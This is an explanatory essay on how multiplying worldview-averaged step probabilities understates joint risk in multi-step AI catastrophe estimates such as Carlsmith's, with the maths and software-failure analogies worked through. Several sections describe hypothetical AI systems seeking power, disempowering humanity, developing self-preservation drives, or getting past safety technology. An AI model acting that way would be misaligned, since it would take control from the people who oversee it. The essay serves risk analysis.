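# How averaging over worldviews hides correlation in multi-step AI risk estimates

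## Multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe and the worldviews behind them

Forecasters often estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by breaking it into steps. Each step is a claim that must be true for the catastrophe to happen in the way the forecaster describes, such as that companies can build AI systems of a certain power, or that those systems turn out to pursue harmful aims. The forecaster gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. Six steps at 60% each give a little under 5%, so the final estimate can be small even when every step seems more likely than not.

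Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps is appealing because it turns a vague worry into something people can argue about and helps forecasters find the step they disagree on. But few forecasters are sure how AI, or the society around it, will behave, and someone torn between two worldviews may well give each step a probability between the ones those worldviews suggest. If every step is likely on one worldview and unlikely on the other, multiplying these in-between probabilities gives a lower risk than the person's own beliefs imply. Forecasters and philosophers disagree about how often anyone makes this mistake, and about whether a properly stated estimate can contain it at all.

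### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the argument concerns an estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The paper sets out a six-premise case that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. Carlsmith worries about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would help those plans.

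The table gives his premises in plain words, with short labels from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the argument. "Aligned" here means that a system would not seek power in ways nobody intended.

| Step | Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
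| 2. Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
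| 6. Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reports the result as about 5%, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In a May 2022 note, he raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new numbers for the individual premises.

He treats these estimates as uncertain. When he used low-end and high-end numbers for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Both headline figures predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They are now more useful as an example of a method than as a forecast.

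### What the multiplication requires

Carlsmith's probability for each premise after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. His 65% for step 4 is the probability that deployed systems will seek power on that scale *supposing that steps 1 to 3 are true*. Mathematicians call this a conditional probability and write it with a vertical bar, read as "given". The forecaster wants the joint probability, which is the probability that all the steps are true.

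A commuter's morning shows how the two fit together. She puts the chance of snow at 20%. If it snows, her bus has a 70% chance of running late; if it does not, 10%. So the chance of snow and a late bus together is 70% of 20%, or 14%. Suppose she also wants to know the chance that she then misses her connecting train. A late bus on a clear day would make her miss it four times in five, but snow delays trains too, so on a snowy day with a late bus the figure is only 40%. That second number is the one she needs:

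P(snow, late bus and missed train) = P(snow) × P(late bus | snow) × P(missed train | snow and late bus) = 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 5.6%

By the chain rule, the joint probability of all the steps equals the probability of the first step times the probability of each later step given all the earlier ones. This holds however the events are related.

Dropping the conditions is safe only when the events are independent, meaning that learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. A coin toss is independent of snow, but snow and a late bus are positively dependent, because each is more probable if the other happens. Across snowy and clear days, the commuter's bus runs late 22% of the time. If she multiplied that by the 20% chance of snow, she would get 4.4%, less than a third of the correct 14%.

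Two events can be positively dependent even if neither causes the other. Suppose a visitor does not know whether the local bus company is well run. If her outward bus is late, she should think a late bus home more likely, because the first delay is evidence that the company is badly run.

Carlsmith's multiplication is therefore correct in form, and in at least one place he shows the conditions changing a number. An appendix recasts the argument in three premises and omits the one about incentives. There he gives alignment difficulty 35% instead of 40%, because without strong incentives to build the systems, misaligned ones are less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. But the conditions are easy to lose when the argument is restated. Thorstad presents the six premises as unconditional claims and notes the change in a footnote. This doesn't matter for his purpose, which is to test the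 reasons for the premises, but anyone who assigned probabilities to his version and multiplied them would be repeating the commuter's error.

### Two worldviews

Estimates of AI catastrophe involve a doubt like the visitor's about the bus company, but on a much larger scale. A worldview here is a general picture of how AI and society work that sets a probability for every step at once. Two simplified worldviews are enough to show the problem.

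In the fast worldview, AI capabilities climb steeply, alignment is hard, and companies and governments respond late or badly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, holds a strong version of the first claim. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become far more capable as a result.

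In the gradual worldview, AI spreads much as earlier technologies did, and people find and correct its faults along the way. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend the claim about pace in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also expect the economic gains to come as gradual, year-on-year improvement, as they explain in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which presents their position beside that of their opponents.

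Both sides see their disagreement as broader than a single forecast. The AI Futures Project calls it "paradigmatic", and Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, warns that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand the other.

Claims about whether people can correct faults matter as much as claims about how fast AI will advance. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. One of its comparisons is between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled permanently. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI. They disagree about, among other things, how fast capabilities will arrive and whether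 people can recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they have with past technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure allows no second attempt.

Beliefs this general affect more than one step. The speed of progress, for example, bears most plainly on step 1, since fast progress makes powerful systems by 2070 more likely, but it also matters to Carlsmith's reasoning about later steps. On step 3, he remarks that fifty years is a long time in which to learn to control what AI systems aim at, but on the fast worldview researchers get much less time. At step 4, he expects a good number of warning shots, failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive, so the step can be true only if the world has not responded to them adequately. Step 5 depends on whether people can contain the damage, and Carlsmith observes that rapid progress leaves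 them less time to gain experience with failures and put remedies in place.

The quality of institutions affects just as many steps. Regulation and liability could make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy (step 3), weak international coordination makes large failures more likely (step 4), and a competent response after a trillion dollars of damage could still prevent the worst outcomes (step 5). A forecaster who thinks governments handle new dangers well has the same reason to lower all three estimates.

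Thorstad points out that the leading arguments for steps 3 and 4 rely on another shared assumption, instrumental convergence. This is the idea that power is useful for so many goals that agents with very different aims will pursue it. The argument for disempowerment needs a stronger version, in which many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established it. A reader who agrees with him should revise their estimates for several steps together.

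Step 6 is less sensitive to the choice of worldview. Its 95% estimate rests largely on a judgement about what would be lost if humans lost control against their will, and people with either worldview can make that judgement.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a second multi-step estimate in which a single outlook sets every probability. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The paper breaks the danger into four uncertain events: AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people; it takes over the main decisions; its goals are misaligned; or, if its goals start out well aligned, it fails to correct them when they later go wrong. The last two are alternative routes to disaster, so the paper multiplies the probabilities along each route and adds the results. It then tabulates the results for a set of stylised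 outlooks. Under a gloomy outlook, the four probabilities are 90%, 95%, 90% and 90%, and the total is 85%. Under one called "Nothing Ever Changes", they are 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the total is 0.38%.

Other rows are mixed. In one, the arrival of such AI is certain and a takeover is 80% likely, but misalignment is only 10% likely, so a worldview need not make every step likely or every step unlikely. Growiec and Prettner chose all these step values themselves to fit overall estimates that well-known people had given in public. The table therefore illustrates the idea of a worldview but isn't evidence that anyone's beliefs line up like this.

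*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can simply switch off a system that misbehaves. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge unprompted. The opinions within each cluster tend to occur together even though they bear on different steps, mainly the fourth and the fifth. The evidence is modest because only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and his map of the clusters includes correlations as low as 0.25.

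*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a smaller and more intensive study by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. In 2023, 22 forecasters and specialists spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group's final median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These questions overlap heavily with Carlsmith's premises. The institute also found more general differences behind these disagreements. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group relied on the record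 of less intelligent species dying out when more intelligent ones arrive.

The two groups hardly differed, though, on whether AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a median of 90% and the concerned group 88%. People with different worldviews can agree on a step, and whether they do depends partly on how the forecaster words it. When the institute asked instead for the date at which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

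### One mind or a panel

In these studies, different people hold the rival worldviews, but one person can also find both plausible. If a forecaster finds the fast and gradual worldviews about equally believable, her unconditional probability for each step is the average of its probabilities under the two worldviews, weighted by how much she believes each. Her beliefs form a worldview mixture, a single state of belief that determines the joint probability she should report, even if she hasn't calculated it. If her multiplication gives a different figure, she has made a mistake about her own beliefs.

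A panel might instead have two members, one certain of the fast worldview and the other certain of the gradual one. Their average for each step may match the lone forecaster's figures exactly, but neither of them believes those averages. Each has their own joint probability. To combine their views, the organiser could average the two joint probabilities, or average each step first and then multiply, and the two methods can give different answers. Readers of Carlsmith's report face this choice because several reviewers put their own numbers on his premises.

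The lone forecaster and the organiser therefore both end up with an average probability for each step. The chain rule justifies multiplying these averages only if each one is a probability conditional on all the earlier steps.

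## How averaging over worldviews makes the steps depend on one another

Suppose the lone forecaster gives the fast and gradual worldviews equal weight, and her estimate has only two steps. Each step is 90% likely on the fast worldview and 30% likely on the gradual one, so her average probability for each step is 60%. Suppose too that the steps would be independent for her if she knew which worldview was right.

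In 1,000 futures distributed in proportion to these beliefs, the fast worldview is right in 500. Among those, the first step is true in 450 and both steps are true in 405. The gradual worldview is right in the other 500, where the first step is true in 150 and both are true in 45. Both steps are true in 450 of the 1,000 futures, so the joint probability is 45%. If she multiplied her two averages, she would get 36%.

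The two figures differ because learning that the first step is true changes how likely each worldview is. The first step is true in 600 futures, and 450 of those are fast ones. If she learns that it is true, she should therefore raise her confidence in the fast worldview from 50% to 75%. The second step is also more likely on that worldview, so her probability for it should rise from 60% to 75%. By the chain rule, the probability of both steps is 75% of 60%, or 45%. The visitor reasoned in the same way when one late bus made her expect another.

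So steps that are independent within every worldview can still be positively dependent for someone who doesn't know which worldview is right.

### The covariance formula

The same reasoning works for any number of worldviews and any probabilities. The forecaster gives each worldview k a weight wₖ, and the weights sum to one. On worldview k, the first step has probability pₖ and the second has probability qₖ.

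Because the steps are independent within worldview k, both are true there with probability pₖqₖ. To get the joint probability, the forecaster averages these products over the worldviews:

P(both steps) = Σ wₖpₖqₖ

The sign Σ means "add up over all the worldviews". This figure is the average of products. If she instead averages each step first, she gets p̄ = Σ wₖpₖ for the first step and q̄ = Σ wₖqₖ for the second. Multiplying them gives p̄q̄, the product of averages.

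The gap between the two figures is a standard statistical quantity, the covariance. To calculate it, she notes how far each step's probability lies above or below its own average on each worldview, multiplies the two deviations together, and averages the results:

Cov(p, q) = Σ wₖ(pₖ − p̄)(qₖ − q̄)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The first is Σ wₖpₖqₖ, the next two are each −p̄q̄, and the last is +p̄q̄. One of the negative terms cancels the positive one, which leaves Σ wₖpₖqₖ − p̄q̄. Therefore:

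average of products = product of averages + Cov(p, q)

In the example, both steps are 30 percentage points above their averages on the fast worldview and 30 points below on the gradual one. The product of the deviations is 0.09 on both worldviews, since 0.3 × 0.3 and (−0.3) × (−0.3) are equal. The covariance is therefore also 0.09, which is the nine-point difference between 36% and 45%.

The covariance is positive when worldviews that give one step an above-average probability tend to do the same for the other. Multiplying the average probabilities gives too low a figure when the covariance is positive and too high a figure when it is negative.

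With only two worldviews there is a short proof that shows where the gap comes from. Let their weights be w and 1 − w. The average of products minus the product of averages is:

wp₁q₁ + (1 − w)p₂q₂ − [wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂] × [wq₁ + (1 − w)q₂]

Once the brackets are multiplied out, p₁q₁ appears w − w² times, which is w(1 − w). The term p₂q₂ appears (1 − w) − (1 − w)² times, which is also w(1 − w). The mixed terms p₁q₂ and p₂q₁ each appear −w(1 − w) times. Everything then factorises:

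gap = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂)

The factor w(1 − w) is positive as long as the forecaster gives both worldviews some weight. Each of the other two factors is the difference between the worldviews' probabilities for one step. If the same worldview gives both steps a higher probability, these factors have the same sign and the gap is positive. If the worldviews agree about either step, the gap is zero. In the example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, as before.

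For three or more worldviews, the gap is the sum of such terms over every pair. *An inequality for correlated measurable functions* (Zucca, 2007) uses this identity to prove a more general result. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% weight to a fast worldview, in which the two steps are 90% and 80% likely, 40% to a middle one (50% and 60%), and 30% to a gradual one (20% and 10%). The fast and middle worldviews add about 1.0 percentage point to the gap, the middle and gradual add 1.8, and the fast and gradual, which are furthest apart, add most of it, 4.4 points. The total is 7.2 points, the difference between the product of her averages, 27.0%, and the joint probability, 34.2%.

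### Five steps

Estimates of AI catastrophe usually have more than two steps, and the gap matters more with each added step. The next table extends the first example to five steps, each still 90% likely under the fast worldview and 30% likely under the gradual one. The numbers are invented to make the effect easy to see.

| Number of steps | All true, fast worldview | All true, gradual worldview | Average of products | Product of averages |
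|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 0.8% | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.2% | 29.6% | 7.8% |

With five steps, the forecaster's beliefs imply a risk of 29.6%:

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ = ½ × 0.590 + ½ × 0.002 = 0.296

Multiplying her averages gives 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, which is little more than a quarter of that.

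Nearly all of the 29.6% comes from the fast worldview. The gradual one contributes about a tenth of a percentage point, because five steps at 30% each almost never all come true. Her risk estimate is therefore roughly the 50% chance that the fast worldview is right times the 59% chance of catastrophe if it is. After the first few steps, each further step lowers this estimate by only about a tenth, because each is 90% likely on the fast worldview, whereas the product of averages falls by 40% with every step.

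For 7.8% to be correct, the forecaster would have to believe that a separate coin toss decides, for each step, whether the fast or the gradual worldview applies. Five tosses can fall in 32 ways, and the fast worldview governs all five steps in only one of them. She would be giving that case a probability of about 3%, although she thinks there is a 50% chance that the fast worldview is right throughout. Nothing in her beliefs supports the 30 cases in which the world switches between worldviews partway through, for instance from steep progress and careless institutions at one step to slow progress and careful institutions at the next.

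The same thing happens with published numbers. Someone who split her belief evenly between Growiec and Prettner's gloomy outlook (85%) and their "Nothing Ever Changes" outlook (0.38%) should put the risk at about 43%. If she averaged the four step probabilities before doing the same calculation, she would get about 22%. Their model has two routes to disaster, so the error can occur even when the steps don't form a single chain.

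### The result for any number of steps

The worked example used equal probabilities for every step, but the direction of the error doesn't depend on that. Suppose the step probabilities rise and fall together across worldviews, meaning that if one worldview makes a step more likely than another worldview does, it makes no other step less likely. Then the average of the products is at least as large as the product of the averages, for any number of steps and worldviews.

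This is a form of Chebyshev's association inequality. *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality* (Jakubowski, 2020) states the simplest version, which applies to two lists of numbers, each running from smallest to largest. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and averaging the products gives at least as much as averaging each list and multiplying the two averages. Zucca's version allows any number of lists and doesn't need the entries to come in a natural order, so it can be applied to worldviews without ranking them first.

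For two steps, the inequality follows from the sum over pairs of worldviews. If the probabilities of the two steps rise and fall together across worldviews, each pair's term is zero or positive, and so is the sum.

For three steps, the trick is to treat the first two as a single combined step, "both are true". Its probability on worldview k is pₖqₖ. Probabilities are never negative, so a worldview that makes each of the two steps at least as likely as another worldview does also makes the combined step at least as likely. The combined step therefore rises and falls with the third, and the two-step result applies to them. Writing rₖ for the third step's probability on worldview k, and r̄ for its average:

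Σ wₖpₖqₖrₖ ≥ (Σ wₖpₖqₖ) × r̄ ≥ p̄ × q̄ × r̄

The same argument extends to any number of further steps. Zucca gives an example in which it fails for three or more quantities when some of them are negative, but this doesn't affect forecasts because probabilities can't be negative.

He also shows that, provided no average is zero, the two figures are equal only if at most one step's probability differs between worldviews. A forecaster can be split between 5% and 95% on one step without any error in the product, as long as her worldviews agree about all the others. Carlsmith's sixth premise, which people with either worldview could put near 95%, adds nothing to the proportional error because it multiplies the right and wrong answers by the same amount.

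Zucca illustrates the inequality with a cycling time trial, in which each rider sets out alone and the fastest time wins. Suppose you race against five rivals, all six of you are equally good, and nobody's time affects anyone else's. Your chance of winning is 1 in 6, about 17%. You have a 50% chance of beating any one rival, but multiplying five of these chances together gives only 1 in 32, about 3%. The product is too low because all five comparisons depend on your time. If you have beaten four rivals, you have probably had a good day and will probably beat the fifth. Your time plays the same role as the worldview in a forecast. There are countless possible times instead of two worldviews, but once your time is fixed, the five comparisons are independent.

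### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Nobody can rerun the arrival of advanced AI to see how often the steps come true together, but software engineers encountered the same formula in a setting where they could count failures.

In the late 1970s and 1980s, many software engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming. Several programmers separately write programs from the same specification, and the computer runs all the programs on each input and accepts the majority's answer. The method was appealing because if two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

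In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked what would happen if some inputs were harder than others. They imagined all the programmers who might write a given program, and defined the intensity θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. Each input also has some probability of occurring when the software is in use.

An engineer now picks two programs at random from this population. On any particular input, one program's failure gives no information about the other's, since she picked the programs separately and already knows how hard the input is. Both fail with probability θ(x)². Across all inputs:

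P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and it equals the covariance of the quantity with itself. The forecaster's formula therefore becomes this one when the two steps are equally probable under each worldview.

| Forecast | Software |
|---|---|
| Worldview | Input |
| Weight of the worldview | Probability that the input comes up |
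| A step is true | A program fails |
| Probability of the step on that worldview | Share of programs that fail on that input |
| Product of averages too low by the covariance | Product of averages too low by the variance |

The weights on inputs are the proportions in which the inputs arrive, whereas a forecaster's weights describe her uncertainty about a single world. But the algebra requires only that the weights sum to one, so it holds for both.

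Eckhardt and Lee explain their result with a pair of similar coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26%, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. The excess is small because the two conditions differ little.

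Among programs picked this way, failures are independent only if every possible input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They also warned against assuming that rare failures must be independent, and gave a made-up example distribution that they considered realistic. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.04 inputs in a million, but under this distribution they both fail on about six in a million, roughly 145 times as many.

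An engineer who assumed that the programs fail independently would think a majority vote among five enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Under the paper's distribution, she would need seventeen.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains the mechanism for software almost as one would for worldviews. If one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so another program given the same input is more likely to fail too. For example, an aircraft's control software has a harder job when landing in severe wind shear than in level flight on a calm day. Littlewood gives a parallel hardware case, which he credits to an engineer named Hughes. A cooling system has two pumps and needs only one to start. If one fails, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other, in the same conditions, is more likely to fail too. In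 the worst case, every pump fails in 10% of conditions and every pump works in the rest. The second pump is then useless, because both fail together 10% of the time, whereas assuming independence would give 1%.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula is narrower than the forecaster's because both programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) removes this restriction by considering programs written by different methods. Each method can have its own pattern of hard inputs, just as each step in a forecast can have its own pattern across worldviews. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance in the formula.

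### The 27-program experiment

The model shows what must follow if some inputs are harder than others, but it takes an experiment to find out whether separately written programs really do fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

They asked students in senior and graduate classes to each write a program from the same specification. Nine programs came from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. The task originally came from an aerospace company. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another and accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different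 set of tests for each program so that the acceptance tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random test cases. They compared the answers with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy in a program's 241 outputs as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed 9,656 times in a million. Yet two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have predicted about 127 such tests. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher.

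The excess grows quickly with the number of programs that fail together. Three or more failed together in 704 of the million tests, while multiplying the individual failure rates predicts fewer than one such test. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. The five-step table shows the same pattern, with a modest gap for two steps and a large one for five, because each extra factor in the product leaves out the shared cause again.

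Some of the faults show how programmers who never spoke to each other wrote programs that failed together. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either zero or 180 degrees if the points are on a line, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

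In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, which counts against the explanation that students at the same university had learned the same bad habits. In a questionnaire, the programmers also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Both findings fit Eckhardt and Lee's idea that the difficulty lies in the input, though the statistical test shows only that the failures were dependent, not why.

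Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result. They had tested only one application, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. But the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Some advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

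Later work supported the main finding. Littlewood cites a second large experiment, from 1991, that also found systems much less reliable than they would be if their programs failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to programmers' methods would do little to prevent the faults behind these shared failures. By 2001, when Littlewood, Popov and Strigini published their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, researchers had shown that engineers could not safely assume independence and had to assess how strongly the programs in a given system depended on one another. The review describes this assessment as hard.

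## When the error is large, small or reversed

In the five-step example, the correct figure of 29.6% is 3.8 times the 7.8% that the forecaster would get by multiplying her averages. With two steps the factor was only 1.25. With ten it would be about 29, because the joint probability would be 17.4% and the product of the averages would be 0.6%.

The size of the error also depends on how far apart the worldviews are. In each row of the next table, a forecaster splits her belief evenly between two worldviews, and her average for every step is 60%, so you can't tell the rows apart from her averages alone.

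| Probability of each step on the two worldviews | Factor at 2 steps | Factor at 5 steps | Factor at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 1.03 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 80% and 40% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 90% and 30% | 1.25 | 3.8 | 29 |

A short formula explains the pattern. Let x be the distance between the average and either worldview's probability, as a fraction of the average. For 90% and 30% the distance is 30 points and the average is 60%, so x is 1/2. For 70% and 50% it is 1/6. Each step is then 1 + x times its average on one worldview and 1 − x times its average on the other. With five steps, dividing the average of products by the product of averages gives:

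factor = ½(1 + x)⁵ + ½(1 − x)⁵ = 1 + 10x² + 5x⁴

The 10 is the number of pairs among five steps. When the worldviews are close together, the last term is tiny and each pair adds about x² to the factor. Ten steps form 45 pairs, so doubling the number of steps much more than doubles the error. Moving the worldviews from 90% and 30% to 70% and 50% cuts x to a third and each pair's contribution to a ninth.

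The error also depends on the weights, and it is proportionally largest for people who think the dangerous worldview is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast worldview a 10% chance. Her average probability for each step is 36%, and multiplying the five steps gives 0.6%. Her beliefs imply a risk of 6.1%, ten times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the fast worldview is right. If she gave that worldview a 90% chance instead, multiplying would give 42%, while the correct figure is 53%.

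### The highest and lowest possible answers

However strongly the steps depend on one another, the joint probability can't exceed the smallest of the steps' averaged probabilities, because all the steps come true only if the least likely one does. If five steps each average 60% across worldviews, the probability that all five come true is at most 60%. A forecaster would reach this limit if she gave 60% probability to a worldview on which every step is certain and 40% to one on which every step is impossible.

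The limit keeps the error small when every step is likely. Five steps at 90% multiply to 59%, and the joint probability can't be more than 90%, so the multiplied figure is too low by at most a factor of about 1.5. The error can be much larger for long lists of unlikely steps. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

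The joint probability sometimes has a lower limit too. Two steps at 60% must both be true at least 20% of the time, because 60% and 60% add up to 20 points more than 100%. With five steps at 60%, the joint probability can be zero. Carlsmith's six figures are conditional probabilities, but if the same six were unconditional averages, the joint probability could be anything from zero to 40%.

### Worldviews that favour different steps

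Multiplying averages can also give too high an answer. Suppose the first step is 90% likely and the second 30% likely on one worldview, and these figures are swapped on the other. Both steps still average 60%, and the product of the averages is still 36%. But on either worldview the chance of both steps is 90% of 30%, so the joint probability is 27%. The covariance is minus nine points, compared with plus nine in the original example.

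Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises could behave like this. On a "loud" worldview, AI systems misbehave early and in public. A trillion dollars of damage is quite likely, but people have learned enough from smaller failures that they usually stop the problem from growing. On a "quiet" worldview, the systems seem to behave well for years. Damage on that scale is less likely, but it would come from very capable systems when people are unprepared. Learning that the damage has happened should make a forecaster more confident in the loud worldview, and so *less* worried about what follows. With the numbers above, her probability for the second step should fall from 60% to 45%.

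In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a future in which a safety technology prevents an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody stops companies from building more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of these gets past the old safety technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further development. A visible accident could persuade people that the danger is real and give rival countries something obvious to agree on.

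Their evidence that people respond this way is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and neither has led to a general ban. They think people will respond this way only if the AI clearly caused the accident and a small technical fix doesn't seem enough to prevent another.

A single step that runs against the others isn't enough to reverse the error in a long estimate. If four of five steps are 90% likely on the fast worldview and 30% on the gradual one, and the fifth is 30% likely on the fast worldview and 90% on the gradual one, the joint probability is 10.2%, still above the 7.8% from multiplying the averaged step probabilities. If two of the five steps run the other way, the joint probability falls to 4.4%. Correction after early failures can cancel the error only if it affects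 a good share of the steps.

### Dependence inside a worldview

So far the steps have been independent within each worldview, and real steps need not be. Let cₖ be the probability of both steps on worldview k, minus the product pₖqₖ that independence would give. For two steps, the total gap then splits into two parts:

joint probability − product of averages = Cov(p, q) + Σ wₖcₖ

The covariance measures the dependence between worldviews, and the sum measures the average dependence within them, which can be positive or negative. Someone certain of the fast worldview may still not know whether the leading company is careless. Carelessness would make both a dangerous design and a botched response more likely, so the steps are positively dependent within that worldview. The dependence can also be negative, if one step triggers a reaction that prevents the next, as when a disaster leads to a ban.

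How finely the forecaster divides her worldviews determines how much of the dependence is in each part. If she splits the fast worldview into one version with a careless leading company and another with a careful one, some of the dependence moves from the second part to the first, but the total doesn't change.

Negative dependence within worldviews can offset the error, but only up to a point. In the two-step example with 90% and 30%, each step fails only 10% of the time on the fast worldview, so both must be true at least 80% of the time. Even if they are never true together on the gradual worldview, the joint probability is at least half of 80%, or 40%, which is more than the 36% from multiplying. With five steps, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 25%, over three times the result of multiplying. But when the worldviews are closer together, at 70% and 50%, the minimum for two steps is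 only 20%, so negative dependence could easily reverse the error.

If a forecaster takes seriously a worldview on which every step is very likely, the direction of the error doesn't depend on the details of how one step leads to the next. But those details may matter more than the differences between the forecaster's worldviews when those differences are slight.

### When survival needs several things to go right

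Some arguments about AI have the opposite structure, in which people must get several things right to avoid disaster. Multiplying averages then understates the chance of survival and overstates the risk. Suppose five precautions must all work, and each is 90% likely to work on a hopeful worldview and 30% likely on a grim one. A forecaster who gives the two worldviews equal weight should put the chance that all five work at 29.6%, and the risk at about 70%. If she multiplied her averages, she would put the risk at 92%.

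This bears on Nate Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). Soares, who has also criticised Carlsmith's estimate, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects advanced AI to be disastrous by default. He puts the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) leads to ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argues that avoiding ruin requires a way to deploy AGI that prevents global destruction, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations in charge that work well enough internally to handle AGI safely.

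Soares also warns against overestimating humanity's general competence, which plausibly affects all three requirements. Suppose someone thinks each requirement is 90% likely to be met if humanity is competent and 30% likely if not, and gives the two cases equal odds. She should put the risk at 62%, but multiplying her 60% average for each requirement gives a 22% chance of meeting all three, and so a risk of 78%.

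This doesn't refute Soares, because a person who is confident that humanity is incompetent has no mixture to average over. At 30% for each requirement, the risk is 97%. But on these numbers, a person can reach an estimate above 90% only if she gives the competent worldview a chance of about one in ten or less. The number of things that have to go right isn't enough to justify that estimate, and she also needs a reason to think that people will handle nearly all of them badly.

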